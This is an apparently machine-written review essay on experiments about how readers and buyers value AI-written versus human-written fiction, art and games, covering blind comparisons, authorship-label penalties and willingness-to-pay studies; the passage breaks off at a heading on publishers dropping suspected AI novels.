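Nakano and colleagues mostly asked readers about the author, while other experiments on AI writing usually ask about the text. Readers may rate an AI-written story lower because it is worse or because they know an AI wrote it. Blind comparisons measure the first effect by hiding who wrote each text, and fixed-text designs measure the second by changing only the stated author. Results of blind comparisons have varied with the readers, the task and the AI model, but an AI label has lowered ratings in most of the large experiments.

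### Imitations of famous authors

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared how well 28 trained writers and AI models could imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Kazuo Ishiguro and Ottessa Moshfegh. Nearly all the writers had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing. For each excerpt of 200–450 words, the writer and the AI model received the same brief, which included twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should contain. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

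The AI models OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from the brief alone. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then trained GPT-4o further (fine-tuned it) on the collected books of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages it would have to imitate.

The 28 writers judged pairs of unlabelled excerpts, but never their own work. In the United States and Britain, 131 college-educated lay readers also judged pairs. Three writers or five lay readers saw each pair, and the majority decided which excerpt was better written.

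| Judges | AI excerpt preferred, brief only (150 pairs) | AI excerpt preferred, after fine-tuning (90 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 17% | 62% |
| Lay readers | 56% | 69% |

The writers initially chose the human excerpt five times out of six, but after fine-tuning they chose the AI model's more often than not. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had helped the writers recognise poor AI prose. The lay readers' 56% is close enough to half that it could be chance, so only their 69% is good evidence of a preference.

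Even the lay readers' preference for the AI excerpts was weak. They agreed with one another only slightly more often than expected by chance, while the writers agreed moderately well. When judges barely agree, a majority vote exaggerates a small leaning. If each lay reader had just over a 60% chance of picking the AI excerpt, the majority of five would pick it about 69% of the time.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised excerpts that flowed well or were easier to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The writers pointed to particular images, the narrator's perspective and places where the prose explained too much. Porter and Machery, who ran an experiment with poems, similarly suggest that people who don't often read poetry like AI-generated poems partly because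 these are simpler, and mistake the complexity of human poems for incoherence.

The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it had trained on an author's complete books, while the writers worked from twenty samples and whatever they already knew. The writers also had to imitate someone else's voice and follow a set summary, which is not how most of them would choose to write. The result is good evidence that an AI model can write a page that trained writers admire, but much weaker evidence that it can write a good novel, because an excerpt of at most 450 words cannot show whether its author can construct a plot.

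### How the writers explained their choices

A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers for about an hour each. They showed each writer ten pairs in which a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred an AI excerpt to another person's. They also read the writers' reasons back to them and asked how they felt about them now.

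Some writers decided they had judged badly. One had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having picked the easier excerpt over the more original one. Others didn't change their opinion of the prose but did change their opinion of AI. One, who had heard that AI models only recycle clichés, now called the model a competent writer, at least line by line, that understood irony. Another was "pretty horrified" at not having noticed.

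A third response was to look for the value of writing outside the finished page. One writer described writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which AI would eliminate. That is a reason to write, but not obviously a reason for anyone else to read the result. Another writer addressed the reader's interest more directly, saying that people buy a book expecting that "there's another mind at work on the other side of this book".

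Only this last remark clearly expresses a reader's preference about how a text was made. The writer who regretted choosing for readability was still trying to judge quality, but had come to doubt that readability was the right standard. The writers also had a personal stake, since many saw AI as a threat to their livelihood, and one said that "you want to always be picking the person". Their interviews show how people can talk themselves out of a preference they formed before they knew who wrote the text, but readers without that stake might not feel the need.

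### Thirty pages of a translated novel

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with longer texts. The study compared published English translations of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with AI translations of the same passages. Two AI agents, one running Claude Opus 4.6 and the other GPT-5.4, drafted, reviewed and revised the AI versions. The 15 readers each read between 12 and 120 books a year.

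Each excerpt was about 8,000 words, or about thirty printed pages. Readers finished one version before starting the other, without knowing which was which, and then said which they would rather continue. At least a day later, they compared the two versions side by side in passages of about 300 words. Each reader did this for two novels, and each novel had two readers.

After reading the whole excerpts, readers chose the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, a slight lead that could be chance with so few comparisons. In the side-by-side passages, they chose the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%), a statistically significant difference. They also rated the human versions as smoother and more acceptable as published translations. One reader praised a human translation for "having soul" and called the AI version a "translation for dummies". Still, when rating how much they wanted to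 read on, readers gave the AI versions high marks in 54% of cases, compared with 66% for the human versions.

The AI translations varied more in quality within a single book, which a short extract may not show if it comes from one of the good pages. Ferstler and colleagues also tried automated measures, including AI models used as judges, and all of them scored the AI translations higher, unlike the readers.

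Translation is an unusual test of human authorship because a person invented the story in both versions. Only the English wording differed, so a reader who preferred the human translation was responding to how the translator had worded another writer's thoughts. Readers couldn't reliably tell which version was which, and correctly identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 attempts. Some relied on poor clues, such as dashes or the belief that AI doesn't swear. Still, they tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, as in Chen and colleagues' picture test.

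Other blind tests have had mixed results. In 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight very short stories online, and 964 people voted on them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the AI stories scored higher on average, although the human ones were by Lawrence and other established authors, including Robin Hobb. The voters chose to take part, so they may not be typical even of fantasy readers.

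Appel, Malecki and colleagues, by contrast, had 100 students write one short story each and ChatGPT write another 100 from similar prompts. They gave each of 380 people, who did not know the purpose of the study, one of the 200 stories. People found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but felt less drawn into the AI stories. A statistical analysis linked this to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns. Better prompting or a newer model might remove this difference in wording.

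### Changing the text and the label together

Researchers can measure the effects of both the actual author and the label by giving some people an AI-written story and others a human-written one, then assigning the labels at random. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University did this in *Bot or not*, published in August 2026. In the published version, the main experiment had 1,682 adult participants. Each read one of six stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Half were told that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

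Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI-written stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. But people rated any story lower on both measures when told that ChatGPT wrote it. AI-written stories labeled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

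Readers in the experiment saw the authorship label before they rated anything, and for about half of them it was false. The experiment compares different people with different beliefs. The headline of Reason Why's *La paradoja de la escritura con IA*, which describes AI writing as losing value when it reveals its authorship, could suggest instead that readers liked a story, learned the truth and changed their minds. None of the readers went through the experience of the writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed.

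In two further experiments, another 905 people read one story by a person and one by an AI, and tried to say which was which. They did no better than chance. People who said they were knowledgeable about AI did somewhat better than others, but people who said they were knowledgeable about fiction did not. Readers were therefore unlikely to notice a false label from the prose.

People who prefer AI writing blind and mark it down when it carries an AI label are not contradicting themselves, because the two results answer different questions. Suppose the average ratings in such an experiment, out of seven, are these:

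| Who really wrote the story | Readers told "a person" | Readers told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Person | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The AI model's story is rated 0.3 higher in both columns, and the AI label lowers the rating by 0.3 in both rows. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Sears and Weisberg found. A reader who isn't told who wrote a story, and assumes that stories have human authors, is roughly in the "a person" column and so prefers the AI model's story.

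With honest labels, the comparison runs diagonally, between an AI model's story labelled as AI and a person's story labelled as human:

$$\text{AI's lead with honest labels} = \text{AI's lead in the text} - \text{label penalty}$$

In the example this is $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$, so the two stories tie. In the research on empathy, sympathetic replies from AI and from people were also rated equally when accurately labelled. If AI stories improve and the label penalty stays the same, readers would rate them above human stories even with accurate labels. A tie between labelled stories is therefore weak evidence that readers don't care who wrote them.

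Studies differ, however, on whether human or AI writing does better regardless of its label. In The Conversation, Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu describe three similar experiments they ran with over 2,000 people. They had ChatGPT write three stories based on descriptions of stories from earlier research, and labelled half the stories as human and half as AI. They measured narrative transportation, the feeling of being absorbed in a story's world. Readers were generally more absorbed by the stories that people had written, however the stories were labelled.

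In the same experiments, readers responded worse to a story they believed was AI-written, whether or not it was, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024). Chu and Liu therefore agree with Sears and Weisberg about the label but disagree about the stories. The difference could come from newer versions of ChatGPT, the choice of stories or different ways of asking about absorption. One study used three AI stories and the other used six stories in total, so a single very good or bad story could also affect the results a lot.

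An experiment run before ChatGPT existed had found the same effect of the label on absorption. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave everyone the same stories by a human writer and changed only the stated author, so nothing about AI prose could have caused the effect. Appel and colleagues summarise the finding as a lower chance that readers become deeply absorbed in a story introduced as AI-generated. Readers may have paid less attention, or found it harder to care about characters they thought no person had imagined.

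### Sixteen experiments on the label

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran the largest set of fixed-text experiments, 16 in all, with 27,491 participants in the United States. They preregistered each experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data. Each person read and rated a short poem, story or other piece of creative prose. On average, people rated a text 6.2% lower when they believed AI had written it.

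In 15 of the experiments, ChatGPT wrote the text and only the label changed. The AI label was either ChatGPT or "an advanced AI model". The human label was "a poet" in the first experiment and usually "a participant in a prior study" after that. Few people expect much literary talent from someone who fills in online surveys. If readers rated the text lower only because they expected AI to write worse, they would have to think it writes worse than such a person does.

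Raj and colleagues used most of their experiments to look for conditions that would shrink or increase the penalty. They found none that did so reliably.

| What they varied | Number of experiments | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | 2 | Larger for enjoyment of first-person poems, but not clearly so for prose |
| Poem or prose, and emotional tone | 1 | No clear change |
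| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | 2 | Smaller with aliens at first, but not when repeated |
| Judging artistry or objective quality | 1 | No clear change |
| Reading about AI's abilities beforehand | 1 | No clear change |
| Giving the AI model a name and other human traits | 5 | Larger in one experiment, but not in the other four |
| Describing AI as a tool that a person used | 4 | Texts with AI help still scored lower than human ones |

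Another experiment tested whether the AI label gives readers mixed feelings, meaning that they see both strong good points and strong bad points in the same text. The label made the text less appealing but did not give readers mixed feelings.

Further tests by Raj and colleagues did not confirm the apparent effects of alien characters or of a humanised AI model. Both effects had plausible explanations. Readers might forgive AI for writing about aliens, since human authors have no experience of them either, and they might resent a machine with a human name and face. But a researcher who tests many variations will find some apparent effects by chance, which is why it matters that Raj and colleagues repeated their work.

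The penalty also did not appear on every measure in every experiment. In the experiment that compared poems and prose, the label clearly reduced enjoyment but not ratings of quality or creativity. In one of the five experiments with a humanised AI model, the label made no clear difference to a text's appeal unless the model had human traits. An effect this small is easy to miss, especially with fewer participants. Todasco and Cesare, for example, found a 4% difference that was not statistically significant.

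Two of the failed attempts bear on why readers mark AI writing down. In one, people read an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities before they judged a story. A pretest had confirmed that the article on emotions raised people's opinion of AI's emotional abilities. If readers marked the story down because they thought AI couldn't write well, the article should have reduced the penalty, but it stayed about the same. This counts against quality inference, though not decisively, because someone can believe that AI is good at recognising emotions and still doubt that it can write a moving story.

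In the last experiment, Raj and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's writing with five stories that had won the *Writer's Digest* short story competition between 2018 and 2022. Readers who believed that AI had written one of these stories rated it 0.39 points less appealing. Weak AI prose therefore cannot explain the penalty. The stories also predate ChatGPT, so the label could not have merely alerted readers to flaws typical of ChatGPT's writing. Readers may still have looked for such flaws and thought they found some.

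Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation. Readers found a text less authentic when it had an AI label, and in every experiment that measured authenticity, the label's effect was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for it. This mediation analysis has the same weakness as the one on handmade products. Asking whether an AI-labelled story is authentic may also come close to asking whether the reader noticed the label, because to many people an authentic story probably means one that comes from a real person's experience.

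Raj and colleagues found that the penalty did not fade between March 2023 and June 2024, when they collected their data. AI models have since become much better writers, and far more people use them. Either change could have altered the size of the penalty. *Bot or not* found the same kind of penalty, so the effect is not limited to one team's experiments.

### When AI only helped

Raj and colleagues also tested a third label, which said that a participant in an earlier study had written the text using an AI model. With the prize-winning stories, this label lowered the appeal rating by 0.390 points, and the label that credited AI alone lowered it by 0.393. In the previous experiment, with ChatGPT's texts, the two reductions were also too similar to tell apart. If readers wanted a person to have chosen as many of the words as possible, a text labelled as written with AI help should have scored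 between one labelled as human and one labelled as AI.

A 2024 experiment suggests that readers' ratings depend on how the writer used AI. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Zhuoyan Li, Chen Liang, Jing Peng and Ming Yin asked people to rate argumentative essays and stories, and told some raters how the writer had used AI. Disclosure lowered the average ratings, especially when AI had generated new content rather than edited the writer's own. It also pushed many of the texts with AI-generated content out of the top ranks. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because people were then just getting used to AI writing assistants, but it separates generating content from editing it, which the label "using an AI model" does not.

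Readers who see only that label have to guess what the person did. If most of them assume that the person typed one sentence and copied the result, they are treating the text as AI-written, and the equal penalties are what we would expect if they care who chose the words.

The equal penalties could also mean that readers react against any mention of AI. The difference Li and colleagues found between editing and generating is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because both labels mention AI. So is Nakano and colleagues' finding that a larger AI share lowered opinions of the author more, though they did not measure opinions of the text. A fairer test for fiction would tell readers exactly which sentences a person wrote and then ask them to rate the story.

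### How much is 6%?

Raj and colleagues asked readers to rate quality, creativity and enjoyment from 1 to 7 in the early experiments, and a text's appeal in the later ones. If a text with a human label averages 5 out of 7, a 6.2% fall takes it to about 4.7, which means readers still like it on average, but slightly less.

The 6% figure depends partly on how researchers number the scale. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6, the text labelled as human-written would average 4, and the 0.31-point loss would be almost 8%. A rating has no natural zero, so a 6% fall in ratings does not mean that readers think the text is worth 6% less.

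Comparing the fall with the ordinary disagreement between readers avoids this problem. In the first of the 16 experiments, on ChatGPT's poems, the correlation between the AI label and the quality rating was −0.069. For two groups of about equal size, a correlation $r$ corresponds to a gap of roughly

$$d \approx 2r = 2 \times (-0.069) \approx -0.14$$

standard deviations. Suppose we pick one reader who believed a poet wrote the poem and one who believed ChatGPT did. With a gap of this size, the first would give the higher rating about 54% of the time, leaving out ties, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The label accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in the ratings. Which poem people read, their taste and their mood together matter far more.

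The penalty is large enough to matter compared with differences between texts. In *Bot or not*, the AI-written stories led the human-written ones by about the same percentage, and newspapers reported that readers preferred AI. An effect of this size could change the order of two stories that a magazine's readers like almost equally, though it would rarely lift a bad story above a good one.

An average can also hide large differences between readers. A fall of 0.31 points could mean that three readers in ten take one point off every AI-labelled text, or that one in ten takes three points off, while the rest ignore the label. Li and colleagues found that people often disagreed more about the same text once they knew AI had helped to write it, which suggests that readers do differ in this way. A small group with strong objections would matter more to a bookseller than a mild dislike shared by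 everyone, since the objectors might refuse to buy.

Ratings cannot show how many readers value a text more when a person chose the words, because readers give up nothing by marking a story down. In the experiment described in Bowdoin's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), readers rated a story lower when it was labelled as AI-generated but were willing to pay just as much to finish it.

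## Do people pay less for work they know an AI made?

Bowdoin's article describes an experiment by two of the college's researchers. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people in the United States the same short story but varied who the readers thought had written it. They then offered the ending in exchange for part of a real bonus or a few minutes of dull work.

### The ending of a short story

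Abel and Johnson asked GPT-4 for a story in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Before reading it, everyone read a short biography of Brown. Abel and Johnson told everyone that the story was unpublished and representative of his writing, and told half of the readers that ChatGPT was the author. The other half presumably took the story to be Brown's. According to the researchers' *Pre-analysis Plan*, Brown had agreed to the use of his name.

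The story broke off as the professor began to answer a student who had used AI to get ideas for an assignment. Each reader then stated the most they would give up to read the ending, both as a share of a 50-cent bonus and as minutes, from zero to six, spent copying out text. A random draw decided whether money or work counted and how much of it the ending required, so readers gained nothing by misstating either maximum. They rated the story on seven scales from 0 to 10 only after stating both maximums.

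| Measure | Average when credited to Brown | Change when credited to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay for the ending | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents |
| Most they would work for the ending | 2.3 minutes | −0.04 minutes |
| Time spent reading the first part | 162 seconds | −4 seconds |
| Narrator sounds authentic | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Deserves a top literary journal | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| Writing is atmospheric | 6.8 | −0.6 |

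The differences in money, work and reading time are all too small to tell from zero, but the differences in ratings are large enough to detect. On an index combining the seven scales, the AI label lowered the score by 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the gap that Raj and colleagues found for the quality of ChatGPT's poems.

Readers did not know that anyone was timing them, so politeness is unlikely to explain the equal reading times. The two groups may still have read differently. When Abel and Johnson asked who had spoken a certain line, 86% of the readers in Brown's group remembered, compared with about 80% in ChatGPT's group.

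Abel and Johnson also asked readers whether they would have offered a different price if the other kind of author had written the story. About 62% said no, 37% said they would pay more for human writing, and 1.5% said they would pay more for AI writing. Most of the 37% said this was because human writing is more meaningful, and nearly two thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. The AI label lowered these readers' ratings by half a standard deviation, yet those who thought they were buying ChatGPT's ending offered almost as much as those who thought they were buying Brown's.

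That looks like a preference about process that people state but don't act on. But the 37% are only about 240 people, split between the two labels, and offers varied widely from person to person, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of three or four cents.

### How much can fifty cents show?

The same problem affects the main result, though less severely. Abel and Johnson estimate that the AI label lowered offers by 0.2 cents, with a standard error of 1.3 cents. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

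$$-0.2 \pm 1.96 \times 1.3 \approx -2.8 \text{ to } +2.3 \text{ cents}$$

A fall of 2.8 cents would be about 15% of the average offer, more than twice the 6.2% fall in ratings that Raj and colleagues found. So the experiment rules out a large fall in offers due to the label, but not one of that size.

We can also ask how far offers should have fallen if readers had acted on their ratings. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. If a fall in ratings caused by the label has the same connection with price, the expected fall is

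$$0.28 \times 4.8 \approx 1.3 \text{ cents}$$

This is well inside the interval. The data cannot distinguish readers who forget their low opinion of a story when they pay from readers who act on it in the usual, rather modest way. (The 4.8 cents is only a correlation, so the true expected fall could be smaller or larger.)

Critics of the experiment are more likely to complain about the small sums, since someone who would never pay $25 for an AI-written novel might not bother to object over 18 cents. The slider readers used to set their price also started in the middle, which may have drawn both groups towards the same figure. But 18 cents was a serious price for an ending that took less than a minute to read. It is about what an American cinema-goer pays per minute of film, and the readers were also prepared to spend more than two minutes copying text.

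Curiosity about the plot doesn't explain the equal offers either, at least not directly. If finding out what the professor does were worth ten cents to every reader, and Brown's authorship another five, readers in Brown's group should have offered fifteen cents and the others ten. The unfinished plot does matter, because everyone had already been paid to read most of the story, including any readers who would never have opened a story by ChatGPT. Abel and Johnson warn that the result may not extend to the decision to start reading.

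The subject of the story could also have hidden a human premium. Readers who thought ChatGPT was the author were more likely to predict that the professor would use AI for his own writing and be happy with the result. Some of them may have wanted to see whether an AI model would recommend itself, which would have raised their offers. Probably not many did, since fewer than 1% said they would pay more for an AI story out of curiosity about AI.

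Brown's name should have made a human premium easier to find. An acclaimed author's name gives readers some assurance of quality, whereas Raj and colleagues usually credited the human version to a participant in an earlier study. But the readers in the ChatGPT group had also read Brown's biography and knew the story was meant to represent his work, so some of his name's appeal may have carried over to the imitation they were pricing. Most readers had also probably never heard of Brown. Someone who has loved six novels by the same writer may want the seventh because she wrote it, and a short biography cannot create that attachment.

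### Auctions of prints and haiku mugs

An experiment could avoid the unfinished plot by selling something people take home. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) registered a plan for one at Newcastle University, *Valuing AI Art*, in which students in groups of four would bid for small art prints, some made by people and some by AI. Each student would see a print and submit a secret bid. The highest bidder would win the print but pay the second-highest bid.

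This rule makes honesty the best strategy, as a randomly drawn price does. If a print is worth $v$ to a bidder who bids $b$, and the highest rival bid is $r$, the bidder's gain is

$$\text{gain} = \begin{cases} v - r & \text{if } b > r \\ 0 & \text{if } b < r \end{cases}$$

A bid decides whether the bidder wins, but not what they pay. Bidding more than $v$, the print's value to them, therefore risks overpaying, and bidding less risks losing a print they could have bought for under $v$. Only one of the ten auctions, drawn at random at the end, counts, so nobody has to save money for a later print.

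Lane and colleagues planned four groups of sixty students. Two would bid on AI images and two on human-made ones, and only one group in each pair would know the source. Comparing the two groups that bid on the same AI images isolates the effect of the label, as a fixed-text design does. Comparing the two informed groups is closer to what happens in a shop, but those groups bid on different images, so the images could also affect the bids.

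The researchers tried to make those prints comparable. They planned to start with 100 human images and 100 from the image generator Midjourney, and to ask online judges how likely it was that a person had made each one. They would keep an image if the judges' average estimate did not differ significantly from 50%. A second group, who did not know the source, would say how much they would pay for each remaining image. The researchers would then pick ten human images covering the range of prices and the ten AI images closest to them in price.

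Prints matched on average value can still draw different bids. Two pictures might each be worth £4 on average, one because everybody mildly likes it and the other because a few people love it. The second would attract some much higher bids in an auction. The matching also relies on hypothetical prices, which the auction is meant to improve on.

Heinrich and colleagues (2026) registered a plan, *Valuing AI Art*, for a larger experiment that extends the method to haikus. A sample of the general public would bid online for prints or for mugs with a haiku on them. The human haikus come from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts, and the AI haikus come from Claude, which wrote some freely and others to match the style of the human ones. The haikus go through the same matching process as the pictures.

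The mugs are a good test of process preference because bidders can read the whole poem before bidding, so they have little need to guess its quality from its author. But as with the prints, the human and AI haikus are matched, not identical, and the 2026 version leaves out the group of bidders who don't know the source. So if people bid more for the mugs with human haikus, the reason might be the label, or those haikus might be better in some way that the matching missed.

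The two experiments also differ in what they could detect. With $n$ people in each group, the smallest gap that an experiment has an 80% chance of finding is roughly

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{2/n}$$

standard deviations. For the planned sixty students per group this is 0.51, and for the 252 adults per group in the later experiment it is 0.25. The 2026 plan gives the standard deviation of the students' bids as 2.33, presumably in pounds. The student auctions could therefore reliably find a human premium of about £1.20, and the later ones a premium of about 60 pence. If human work were worth 60 pence extra to bidders, the first experiment would probably have missed it and the second would probably have found it, without any change in what people like. The later bidders were also older and less uniform than a pool of students, and they saw different pictures.

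In both plans the researchers predicted lower bids for work labelled as AI-made, but they wrote this before anyone had bid, so the predictions are not evidence. The student auctions led to the working paper *No silver lining* (2025). In July 2026 the Hamburg University of Technology announced the follow-up, *A Silver Lining?* (2026), by Lane, Pickard, Walker and Heinrich. The plans describe how to measure whether people pay more for a short poem written by a person, but neither they nor the announcement reports how the bids for human and AI work compared.

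### A market in computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market in which people competed with AI for customers. Their three studies had 1,025 participants in the United States and produced more than 1,600 computer games. Each human designer began with a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, playing the new version after each round. For the AI-designed games, another AI model wrote a single set of instructions and the same coding agent carried them out. Some of the designers were amateurs, and 180 worked in creative jobs such as game development and graphic design.

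Customers tried a game and then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. Those who did not know whether a person or an AI had designed each game offered an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI-designed games, and those who knew offered 6.0 cents more.

The AI's lead shrank by only 0.8 cents when customers knew the source, a drop that could easily be chance. It should have shrunk more if customers valued human design for its own sake. Customers who did not know the source could not tell the two kinds of games apart. They gave the AI-designed games a 59% chance of being human-designed, and the human-designed games 58%. So the other customers learned something new from the labels, and they still preferred the AI's games.

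In one respect, this is a better test of process preference than the unfinished story. Customers played the game before they named a price, so they could judge its quality for themselves, whereas Abel and Johnson's readers bid for pages they had not seen. Conlon and Schwardmann also addressed a possible objection to the story experiment, that the readers' money did not obviously go to a writer. They told one group of customers that the human designer would receive the amount they offered, and another that their offer would not affect the designer's pay. This made no detectable difference, even though concern for creators' livelihoods was a common reason for favouring human writing among Abel and Johnson's readers.

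This result is also imprecise. Conlon and Schwardmann report a p-value of 0.79 for the 0.8-cent difference, which implies a standard error of about 3 cents. By this rough calculation, customers could value human design at up to about 7 cents extra per game, when they typically offered about 40 cents. A premium that large would be enough to cancel the AI's lead.

The human-designed games also relied on AI. Designers supplied ideas and the AI model wrote the code, and in the first study the label described the designer as a participant "who worked with an AI". Raj and colleagues found that readers marked down a text written with AI help as much as one credited to AI alone, so customers may likewise have seen both kinds of game as AI-made. A game that a person programmed without AI would be a closer parallel to a novel by a person, but no customer had the chance to pay extra for one.

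Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about "superstar markets, such as music or books", where a few people attract most of the attention. They also accept that customers might care more about human makers if they got to know them. The designers in their study were anonymous strangers who had spent a few minutes on each game, and very few books are written that way.

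Another reason for caution is that a short arcade game contains no claims about its designer. The line "I buried my father in April" means something different when it is attributed to an AI model, but falling blocks are the same whoever thought of them. Granulo and colleagues found that the preference for human labour is weaker for goods that people buy for their function, and a one-minute game is probably closer to such goods than a memoir is.

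### Imas's case for a lasting human premium

The economist Alex Imas expects people to spend more on human work as AI improves. His argument in *What will be scarce?* starts from the history of farming. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in agriculture, and now fewer than 2% are. Machines made food cheap, people became richer, and they spent the extra money on other things because they could only eat so much. Imas thinks AI will likewise make whatever it can produce cheaper, and people will spend more of their income on goods and services in which the person providing them is part of the value. He calls these the relational sector, and includes teaching, nursing, hospitality and craftwork as well as art.

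Imas argues that people will not get their fill of relational goods as they did of food, since people want things partly because others want them and cannot have them. Such desires depend on comparison, so getting richer does not satisfy them. In experiments he ran with Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it.

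Some of Imas's other evidence is weaker. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But nobody in 2022 could buy an automated teacher as good as a human one, so this spending doesn't show that people would still pay for a person if they had a good alternative. Imas also points to Starbucks, which reversed some of its automation and hired more baristas. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups made customers stay longer, but he also credited ceramic cups and better seats.

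The most direct evidence on AI comes from an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel. People bid for physical art prints, and the researchers varied how much AI was supposedly involved and whether there was one copy or many. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art and 21% to the value of AI-generated art. He concludes that AI involvement makes even a unique print feel reproducible. He gives no sample size or margin of error for these figures, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is.

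It is easy to misread these figures as saying that people will pay 44% more for human art. They compare one copy with many copies, separately for each kind of art. Let $H$ be the value of a human-made print with many copies and $A$ the value of an AI-generated one with many copies. When each is the only copy, the ratio of their values is

$$\frac{1.44H}{1.21A} \approx 1.19 \times \frac{H}{A}$$

Exclusivity raises the ratio of the human print's value to the AI print's by about 19%, whatever the ratio was before. If both prints are worth $10 when there are many copies, the unique human print is worth $14.40 and the unique AI print $12.10. But if the AI print starts at $12 and the human print still starts at $10, the unique AI print is worth $14.52, slightly more than the human one.

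Most writing is sold in many copies, so the ratio that matters for an ordinary novel is $H/A$, which can't be calculated from the two percentages. Imas's idea might still apply to the work rather than the copy. A reader could feel that an AI-written novel is only one of many the model could easily have produced, much as Chiang expects viewers to tire of a machine that makes a new image at every press of a button. Testing this would require a separate experiment, with texts that exist in many copies and differ only in how easily someone could generate more like them.

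Imas's theory and the experiments on payment do not contradict each other, because he expects the premium to be largest for exclusive goods and for people who already have plenty of everything else. Abel and Johnson sold the end of a story, which anyone could have, to people earning $2.50 for twelve minutes. Their result does count a little against Imas's simpler claim, made under the heading of a "Humanness Premium" in *Someday we will all be artists*, that humanness is central to what people consume when they engage with art. If it were central to fiction, some of the readers who were told an AI wrote the story should have offered noticeably less.

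### Why ratings might fall when payments do not

The simplest explanation is that readers lose nothing by expressing disapproval in a rating, but they miss the ending if they express it by refusing to pay. Economists have long found that what people say they would pay differs from what they actually pay. Horton and colleagues found that prices fell by up to 62% for paintings labelled as AI-made, but nobody had to pay those prices.

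Abel and Johnson's data fit this explanation fairly well. The AI label lowered ratings among readers who said they valued human writing more, and barely changed them among readers who said they valued both equally. This suggests the ratings partly expressed an opinion about AI. However, Abel and Johnson asked about that preference last, so someone who had just given ChatGPT's story a low mark may have said they valued human writing more in order to sound consistent.

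Ratings and payments may also measure different things. The AI label hardly affected how complex readers found the characters, and its effect on their interest in the characters' struggles was small and uncertain. It had much larger effects on how authentic they found the narrator and whether they thought the story deserved publication in a literary journal. A person who buys the ending mainly wants to know what happens, and can want to find out what the professor tells the student even if the narrator seems fake.

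*Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) offers some support for this. In it, 117 people rated texts by four unnamed AI models and made incentivised bids for access to them. Their preferences about style were consistent, but they did not bid significantly more for the texts they found more beautiful. The sample was small, though, and in the two larger experiments ratings did predict what people would pay. Ratings predict prices only roughly, and a label that moves ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation may move prices too little for these experiments to detect.

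Equal payments fit poorly with quality inference as well as with process preference. If the AI label made readers expect worse writing, they should have offered less for the ending. Either the label had little effect on any part of $Q + E + P$, or its effects cancelled out, as they would if ChatGPT put some readers off and made others curious.

Labels sometimes change what people do. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed more than 3,600 people in the United States and the Netherlands the same slogans for a public health campaign, credited either to an AI system or to a human professional. Those who thought AI had written the slogans were 13% less likely to contribute one of their own. Writing a slogan takes effort, so the study measured more than stated opinions. But contributing is a different decision from buying, and people may have thought that a campaign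 with an AI system did not need their help.

An average offer, like an average rating, can also hide a few readers who object strongly. If one reader in twenty would pay nothing for ChatGPT's ending and everyone else ignored the label, the average would fall by about 0.9 cents, and Abel and Johnson probably would not have detected the drop. Those readers would be the least likely to start an AI-written story outside an experiment, where nobody pays them to read the first part.

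## Do publishers and book buyers act on how a book was written?

In 2026 several publishers and literary agents dropped novels they suspected AI had helped to write. Most of them had already praised or published the same text, so the cases resemble experiments that hold the text fixed, with real money at stake.

### Novels that publishers and agents dropped

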